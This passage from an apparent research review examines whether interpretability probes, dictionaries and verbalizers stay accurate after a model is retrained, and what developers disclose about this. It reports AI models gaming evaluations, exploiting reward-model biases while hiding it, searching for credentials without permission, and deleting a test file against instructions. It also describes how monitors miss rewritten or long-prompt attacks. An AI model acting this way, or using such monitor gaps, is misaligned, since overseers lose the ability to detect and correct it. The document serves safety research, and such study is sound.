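Another method recomputes the means and standard deviations that the probe uses to standardise activations. Recomputing them from live traffic left the false-positive rate at 5 to 24 times its target, and in eight of nine comparisons it was worse than no repair. The probe's original means came from a set that was half harmful, so they lay midway between the two classes. Live traffic is nearly all benign, so its mean lies close to the benign class. If the classes are 3 standard deviations apart, as in the earlier examples, switching to the traffic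 mean raises every score by about 1.5 standard deviations and increases the false-positive rate from 1% to about 20%. Recomputing from the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, brought the rate to between 1.0 and 1.7 times its target.

### How realignment works

A new threshold can't fix a probe that ranks prompts badly. Realignment is meant to restore the ranking by mapping the retrained model's activations back into the original model's coordinates.

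1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, with identical tokens. At the probe's layer and position, each prompt gives a pair of activations, h from the old checkpoint and h′ from the new one.
2. Fit a map from new to old. Least squares finds the matrix A and vector a that minimise the sum of ‖h − (A·h′ + a)‖² over all pairs. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖A‖², which keeps the entries of A small. An orthogonal Procrustes map only lets A rotate or reflect the activations, so lengths and angles stay the same.
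3. Apply the old probe to the mapped activations, which gives the score w·(A·h′ + a) + b.
4. Test the result on labelled prompts that played no part in fitting the map.

Each kind of map has a direct formula. Let H and H′ hold the old and new activations, one row per prompt, after subtracting each checkpoint's mean. The ridge map is

A = HᵀH′(H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. For the Procrustes map, one factorises HᵀH′ into USVᵀ by singular value decomposition and takes A = UVᵀ.

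Suppose retraining only reorders the coordinates, so that the activation (4, 1, 2) becomes (1, 2, 4). The toy probe with w = (0.5, 1, −1) and b = −0.4 gave the old activation a score of 0.6, just above its threshold of 0.5, but it gives the new one −1.9. Restoring the old coordinate order returns the score to 0.6.

The auditor doesn't have to map every activation during monitoring, because

w·(A·h′ + a) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·a + b).

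The realigned probe is an ordinary linear probe with new weights, which are (1, −1, 0.5) in the toy example. With least squares or ridge, regressing the old probe's scores on the new activations gives the same weights. In effect, realignment trains a new probe using the old one's scores in place of labels, so the new probe also repeats the old one's mistakes.

This is useful when the property belongs to the prompt, as harmfulness does, but it could mislead an auditor who is checking a property of the model, such as a belief. For example, if retraining leads a model to believe that a fictional company is real, a map fitted on text about that company may learn to predict the old belief from the new activations. The realigned truth probe would then fail to show the change.

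Realignment also needs the old checkpoint, or activations saved from it. Saving one vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of 10,000 prompts takes only about 82 megabytes per layer. But an auditor who has only the saved activations can't use other prompts, layers or positions. A full map between 4,096-dimensional spaces has 16.8 million entries, and least squares without a penalty needs at least 4,097 pairs of old and new activations to determine them.

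Steering vectors have to be mapped in the opposite direction, from the old coordinates to the new ones. To get the effect of adding v in the old coordinates, the auditor adds A⁻¹v to the new activations. The later layers may still respond differently, so the mapped vector needs a behavioural test.

### Does realignment repair a probe?

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, using one map for each combination of model, update and layer. In 105 cells, AUROC hadn't dropped enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, so Duan never needed the more demanding repairs of recalibrating the scores, fitting a small classifier with a few labels, or retraining the probe.

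Personal-data probes made up 51 of the 111. Realignment returned their AUROC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The 27 repaired harmfulness cells belong to a group whose AUROC returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching each prompt with itself across the two versions of the model.

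The 111 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because two models, three updates and six layers gave at most 36 maps, and each map served several cells. Duan's criterion is also lenient, since a repair counts as a success if it recovers half of the lost AUROC or brings AUROC above 0.70. Many repairs did much better than this, although the recovered values are the best label-free results for each property, and choosing the best may have inflated them slightly.

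Shire and Kim got a less favourable result. They fitted ridge and Procrustes maps on stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. They tested three groups of nine comparisons. The first-phase group covers seven updates, two of which were tested on two datasets each. The second-phase group covers nine chat-model updates and post-training steps, and the last group covers nine adapters they trained themselves. The table shows how often the false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

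| Group | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Their own adapters | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria for AUROC, either before or after realignment, so realignment had no lost ranking ability to repair.

The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. Suppose a map restores the ranking perfectly but makes every score a fifth too small. As in the earlier rescaling example, AUROC is still 0.983, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Duan would count this as a complete repair, while Shire and Kim would count it as a failure.

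A ridge map can cause this kind of error, because its penalty pulls poorly predicted activations towards their mean, which bunches the scores together. The evidence that this happened is mixed. In an early run with a different probe setting, Shire and Kim found that Procrustes maps, which don't shrink anything, came closer to the target rate in at least five of seven pairs. With their final probe setting, averaged over all layers, Procrustes maps came closer in only two of seven.

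An auditor can combine the two repairs by realigning the activations and then re-setting the threshold on the mapped scores of benign prompts. Those prompts should be different from the ones used to fit the map, because a map with millions of entries fits the prompts it was fitted on better than new ones. If the probe wasn't stale, re-setting the threshold alone is simpler.

Realignment doesn't always restore the ranking, either. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous submission, which tracked probes through three stages of post-training in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Realignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refit one, but the realigned probe sometimes levelled off below the refit probe or did worse than the frozen one.

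### Refitting with labels

Duan ranks labelled retraining as the most expensive repair. That is right if someone has to label new examples, but labels that describe the prompt carry over from the old checkpoint. Refitting then means running a few thousand stored prompts through the new model (3,200 in Shire and Kim's recipe). This may take less compute than realignment, which runs its prompts through both checkpoints unless someone saved the old activations.

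Realignment aims only to reproduce the old scores, while refitting can also find separation that the old probe missed, as it did on some of Tsatsos's instruction-tuned models. In 16 of Shire and Kim's comparisons, including some with their own adapters, refit probes ranked prompts about as well on the new checkpoint as the original probes had on the old one, with a median AUROC change of +0.002. The information was still readable, and the main damage was to the threshold. A refit probe has a new score scale, so it always needs a new threshold.

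Realignment is more useful when the labels describe what the model did. An auditor might need to collect hundreds of new lies to refit a deception probe, but can realign the old probe using ordinary text. The caution about properties of the model still applies, so the auditor still needs some labelled lies to test the realigned probe. Realignment also saves work when many probes read the same layer, because the same map can be used for all of them.

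### Updating a dictionary

An auditor could in principle pass the new model's realigned activations through the old dictionary and keep its feature labels. But Duan and Dingeto tested realignment only on probes, and small errors in the realignment map could switch dictionary features on or off. Continuing to train the dictionary on the new model's activations is the better-tested repair.

The 2024 study of transfer on Mistral-7B gives an early estimate of how much data recalibration needs. The researchers fine-tuned the base model's dictionary, which has about 131,000 features, on 5 million activations from the chat model. Training a chat dictionary from scratch had taken 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. The fine-tuned dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the one trained from scratch, and it used fewer features per token. It also handled the unusually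 large activations that the frozen dictionary had reconstructed badly. This was a first attempt at one layer, and the researchers hadn't tuned the settings.

They didn't check whether the features were still interpretable or had kept their meaning. Gupte and colleagues showed that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that old labels still fit, so reduced training doesn't remove the need to check them.

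Labelling can take more work than training. If a language model reads 20 texts for each feature, relabelling 131,000 features means reading 2.6 million texts, and relabelling the 34 million features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built would mean reading 680 million. Fine-tuning the dictionary lets each feature keep its number, so an auditor can start with the features the audit uses and those whose directions have changed most. If the dictionary is instead trained from scratch, feature 500 in the new one is unrelated to feature 500 in the old one, so the labelling has to start again.

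### Deciding which probes to test first

An organisation with many probes might want to know which ones an update is likely to damage. Duan built a predictor that estimates how much AUROC a probe will lose, using information available before the test. Its inputs include the model, the property, the layer, the kind of update, and both how well the probe worked and how far apart the two classes were on the old checkpoint.

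The predictor has to beat a lookup table that predicts the average loss in similar past cases. Duan compared the two by leaving a group of cells out of training and measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses in that group.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One property | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
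| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 |

The gain was largest for an unfamiliar family of updates and smallest for an unfamiliar model, although the study had only two models. Each row compares the best of 16 predictor configurations with the best of eight lookup tables, which slightly favours the predictor. Much of the predictor's accuracy came from basic facts about the cell. In a separate comparison, those facts alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the measurements of the probe and activations raised it only to 0.703.

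When 30% of the cells could be tested, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than a lookup table or random selection. Random selection would find 30% of them on average, so if the 38 points are measured against it, the predictor found up to about 68%. A perfect ranking would have found nearly all of them, because only 30.5% of the cells had a big drop.

Duan calls this "triage, not certification" and says that it must not replace remeasuring the probes. The warning is justified because the predictions were off by about 0.025 AUROC on average, half the threshold for a big drop. A probe with a predicted loss of 0.03 could easily have an actual loss above or below that threshold.

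The predictor also needs past tests to learn from, and Duan had 2,520 cells. For a handful of probes with reusable labels, testing them all is simpler than building a predictor. A predictor would save more work where every test requires new labels, as for deception, but Duan tried it only on probes whose labels describe the text.

### Probes that read angles

A different approach is to design probes that need less repair. In Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the design is an anchored probe. It compares each input with a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For an input with activation h and an anchor with activation aⱼ, it calculates the angle

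rⱼ = arccos(h·aⱼ / (‖h‖ ‖aⱼ‖)).

With 300 anchors, the probe's input is 300 angles instead of thousands of coordinates. The angles don't change if retraining rotates all activations or multiplies them by the same positive factor, as long as the auditor also runs the anchors through the new checkpoint. They can change if retraining shifts all activations by the same vector. The main version joins the activations from many layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a layer.

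Bakker and Louizos used XSTest prompts to fit probes to instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They then trained adapters on 256 or 512 examples of refusals, each with and without quantization. The table shows the range of average drops in AUROC across these four updates. The single-layer results are averages over six layers, and the last column is for one probe that combines those six layers.

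| Model | Standard, single layer | Anchored, single layer | Anchored, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

The six-layer anchored probes lost much less than the standard ones, but the reason is unclear. Resistance to rotation can't explain it, because these probes used the anchors' activations from the old checkpoint. When the researchers ran the anchors through the updated model, the six-layer probes usually did about the same or worse, with losses of up to 0.065 on the smaller model. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes lost more than standard ones after most updates. Much of the six-layer probes' advantage may therefore come from combining layers, so a standard probe that reads all six layers would be a fairer comparison.

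The six-layer probes also started with AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.995, and at values this high even a large loss of separation has little effect on AUROC. By the earlier formula for d′, a fall from 0.993 to 0.951 removes about a third of the separation. The study reports only changes in AUROC for these updates, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would still work.

The standard probes' losses are surprising because Duan's refusal probes lost a median of only 0.005 on XSTest. That figure includes quantization, and a median can hide large losses at a few layers, but large drops in Duan's study were also rare after fine-tuning. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, and neither isolates the cause of the difference. A refusal probe's good record in one study therefore doesn't justify skipping the test after another round of refusal training.

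Bakker and Louizos designed anchored probes mainly to work across separately trained models. The probes usually kept most of their performance when transferred, but some failed badly. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUROC of only 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. An anchored probe fitted to that model reached 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the information. An anchored probe therefore still needs a transfer test. It also has to be in place before the update, and it requires activations from several layers for every input it monitors.

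### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's method changes the model instead of the probe. It is the method behind the Pythia-160M experiment described earlier, in which extra linear classifiers, or heads, kept the presence of certain words readable. The developer trains the heads and the model together on a total loss of

language-modelling loss + λ × heads' loss,

where λ sets how much the heads matter.

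Keeping 64 words readable raised the model's ordinary loss by 0.010 (about 1% higher perplexity), with a 95% interval that included zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 (15% to 22% higher perplexity). That run also gave the heads ten times as much weight, so the number of words isn't the only reason for the larger increase.

The heads can reach a low loss even when the method fails. In one run with 512 words, they did so by always predicting that a word was absent, because most words are absent from most texts. A separate probe showed that the words were no easier to read than before. Giving the present and absent cases equal weight in the loss fixed this.

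The heads protect only the information a developer chooses. The developer has to keep training them through later stages, because that information soon fades without them. Dingeto reports that training the heads intermittently maintained the information with about a tenth of the compute.

This method keeps information in the model, but where the information is stored can still change. Dingeto measured success with newly fitted probes, so an auditor's frozen probe could still become inaccurate. The heads adapt as the model changes, and a developer could give them to auditors, who should still compare them with their own probes. A developer would also have to label deception throughout training, which is much harder than labeling whether a word is present.

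## What do developers disclose about the checkpoint their tools were built on?

To judge whether a developer's audit tool was out of date, an outside reader needs to know which checkpoint the developer fitted it on, which one they audited, whether anyone tested the tool on the audited checkpoint, and what the test showed. Developers publish some of this in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, and some in research papers.

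### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers all four points for its sparse dictionary. Anthropic trained the dictionary on the middle layer of one post-training checkpoint, then used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. It checked whether the dictionary transferred to other checkpoints and reports that reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once) "remained stable". Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say how much training separated the dictionary's checkpoint from the final model.

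Stable reconstruction doesn't show that the feature labels remained accurate after post-training, but other results in the card are some evidence that they did. Feature activations on ordinary pretraining documents barely changed between the two checkpoints, which would be surprising if post-training had substantially changed what the features respond to. The changes were more specific on scenarios that could elicit misbehavior, where several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activations rose most.

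Anthropic then tested whether these features affected the final model's behaviour. In 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, the unmodified model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. The researchers suppressed 14 directions one at a time: ten dictionary features and four vectors built from contrasting prompts. Each suppression made the model mention testing less often, and some raised the misbehaviour rate, to 8–9% at most. Ten random features of the same strength had a smaller effect on mentions of testing and caused no misbehaviour.

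The same experiment on an earlier checkpoint had stronger effects. Mentions of testing fell to zero for almost every direction, and misbehaviour rose more than in the final model. Anthropic concludes that the final model had improved in ways that don't depend on recognising a test. That may be right, but the directions may also have worked less well on the final model, which mentioned testing more often to begin with. Anthropic tuned the steering strengths by hand and doesn't specify in the card whether it recomputed the contrasting-prompt vectors for each checkpoint.

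Anthropic ran another test on only the earlier checkpoint, because the final model mentioned testing so often that it gave too few replies that didn't to analyse. The test found that the features' activations weakly predicted which replies would contain misbehaviour.

The card also includes a comparison that needs no fitted tool. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and Anthropic exaggerated the difference between an old and a new model by sampling from

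amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits).

With α above zero, the model mentioned testing more often and earlier, which agrees with what the dictionary had shown. The method can't become outdated because it has no stored parts, but it does require the old model's weights.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used more internal tools on the next example, Claude Mythos Preview, but disclosed less about whether they transfer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it trained the dictionary on "a model snapshot from post-training", at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It built an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words, from an earlier version of the model. It ran the analyses on various early versions and warns that the behaviour they show may not be representative of the final version.

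The card's section on these methods reports no transfer check. Anthropic ran one for Sonnet 4.5 and may have run one here without reporting it. Readers also have to track which checkpoint each result comes from, because the card uses more than one and most of its behavioural results come from the final one.

One reason to want such a check is Anthropic's report that the causal effects of individual features often changed over post-training. If so, a rise in a feature's activation can't by itself explain a change in behaviour.

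Retraining that changes the length of activations could weaken or even reverse the apparent effect of an old steering vector, because the direction of the effect can depend on steering strength. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos Preview searched for credentials it had no permission to use, and strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made it stop and refuse. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification suppressed it.

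Anthropic also used the dictionary to monitor reinforcement learning. It periodically sampled transcripts, recorded the highest activation of each chosen feature, and flagged transcripts above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. The monitor found real problems, such as the model emptying files when it had no tool to delete them, but these findings don't show how many problems it missed. In describing the method, Anthropic doesn't say which checkpoint produced the calibration set, so the cutoff may have been out of date.

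In another case, the model deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files, and two tools gave conflicting results. On about 10% of tokens, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned someone grading the work, but Anthropic found no dictionary feature for this. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects the dictionary was too small to have learned the feature. A feature that no longer fired properly after retraining could have produced the same result. Either way, an audit that used only the dictionary would have found no sign of grading.

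Anthropic also suppressed test awareness in Mythos Preview, but the results it reports are from an early version, so they are only indirect evidence about the final model. Misbehaviour in that version rose moderately but stayed below the rates of two earlier, unsteered Claude models.

### Tools that describe activations in words

The verbalizer is one half of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic builds one. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and a second language model, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both start as copies of the model under study. After a warm-up on summaries written by Claude, training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The finished NLAs account for 60% to 80% of the variance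 in the activations.

Anthropic used an NLA in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early checkpoints sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model switched to Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

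Fraser-Taliante and colleagues write that they typically start NLAs for Claude models from either the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning or an early reinforcement learning checkpoint. They don't specify which they used for Opus 4.6. They report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model, but give no figures and say they "did not study this carefully".

An auditor could check part of this without labels by measuring how well the NLA reconstructs activations from the new checkpoint. But good reconstruction doesn't mean the descriptions are true. During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims about the input text stayed roughly flat.

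The most impressive audit result came from an NLA built from the audited model itself. The researchers took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the model's training data. But because the researchers had started the NLA from the flawed model, its weights already contained some information about the flaw. The experiment doesn't show how well an NLA would do if it started from a checkpoint that predates the flaw and so lacked that information.

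Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a test that auditors could repeat on each new checkpoint. They steered Opus 4.6 towards test awareness and then away from it. On all six evaluations, the NLA found awareness in more transcripts when the model was steered towards it and in fewer when it was steered away. This test can serve as a positive control even when natural examples are scarce, provided the steering vector still works.

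### Probes in service

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google deployed. The researchers set each threshold on a separate validation set, weighting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

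Their main results concern new kinds of input. The table shows the percentage of attacks that three of the probes missed.

| Probe | Short prompts | Long prompts | Multi-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 14 | 99 | 63 | 70 |
| Attention, weighted average over tokens | 10 | 88 | 36 | 2 |
| Attention, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 9 | 3 | 26 | 2 |

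The first two probes missed most short attacks inside very long prompts because they average over all tokens, and a short attack has little effect on that average. Retraining did not contribute to these misses. Training an attention probe on long prompts also largely solved the problem, but raised the training cost 22-fold. Even the best design in the table missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

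In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested probes on new inputs, but they don't report moving a probe to a new version of the monitored model. They fitted the probes to a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The best probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. The test set included 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack Claude 3.5 models, which had different safeguards. The researchers warn that the probes might do worse against attacks aimed directly at them.

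Both studies also combine a probe with a slower classifier, a language model that reads the conversation. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones on. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. Retraining the monitored model can change which prompts reach the second classifier, even though it doesn't change what that classifier reads. If every probe score falls, some harmful prompts will drop below the lower cutoff and won't be sent to the second classifier.

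### The disclosures side by side

| Source and tool | Fitted on | Used on | Transfer check reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 dictionary | A post-training checkpoint | An early post-training checkpoint and the final model | Yes, for reconstruction error and sparsity | Stable, no figures |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 steering | Dictionary as above; checkpoint for the other vectors not stated | The final model and an earlier checkpoint | Behaviour compared on both | Stronger effects on the earlier checkpoint |
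| Anthropic, Mythos Preview dictionary | A post-training checkpoint | Various early versions | None in the section on internal methods | Feature effects often changed over post-training |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview verbalizer | An earlier version | Various early versions | None in that section | – |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, NLAs | Typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, or an early one from reinforcement learning | Opus 4.6, including early checkpoints | Informal | Good transfer, no figures |
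| Kramár and colleagues, probes | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Main results test new inputs | Large losses for some probes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probes | A Claude 3 Sonnet model | The same model | None for new versions; new inputs tested | About as good as a classifier 2% of the model's size |

### What an outside reader would need

The most useful disclosure would be the tool's detection rate and false-alarm rate on the audited checkpoint, with the number of examples behind each. For example, Anthropic used the verbalizer and the model's own text to look for test awareness in Mythos Preview, and found it in 7.6% of turns in its automated audits and about 0.3% in ordinary internal coding sessions. Suppose that 0.3% is the false-alarm rate, and count the audits' ambiguous turns as negative. The true share of aware turns in the audits is then about 9% if the method catches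 80% of them, or about 18% if it catches 40%. Anthropic gives no detection rate, so a reader can't choose between these figures.

A reader would also need:

- an identifier for each checkpoint, and the kind and amount of training between the tool's checkpoint and the audited one
- the origin of stored parts such as thresholds, calibration sets and feature labels, and whether the developer updated them
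- the results of the tools on the released model, kept separate from those on earlier versions
- any changes the developer made to training because of what the tools found.

Anthropic discloses that it sometimes fixed training problems that its feature monitor had found in Mythos Preview, but that it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. A reader would still need to know how often it made such fixes before treating a later lack of alarms as independent evidence.

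### The case for reusing tools

Developers have little time between the final checkpoint and release. For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic allowed 24 hours for an alignment review before wide internal use. The reinforcement-learning stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, which is much smaller than the leading models, took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. A developer that waited for the final weights to build all its tools would have to delay the release or audit with fewer tools.

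Early checkpoints can also be better subjects for study. Anthropic examined destructive actions in an earlier version of Mythos Preview because they were more common there. The early Sonnet 4.5 checkpoint gave researchers examples of replies that the final model rarely produced. Such examples help researchers learn how a behaviour works and build tools to detect it.

These are good reasons to build tools early, but they don't justify skipping a quick check on the final model with stored examples. If there isn't time for that check before release, the developer can publish the results afterwards. Anthropic corrected both system cards after publication and listed the changes at the front, and it could add late transfer checks the same way.
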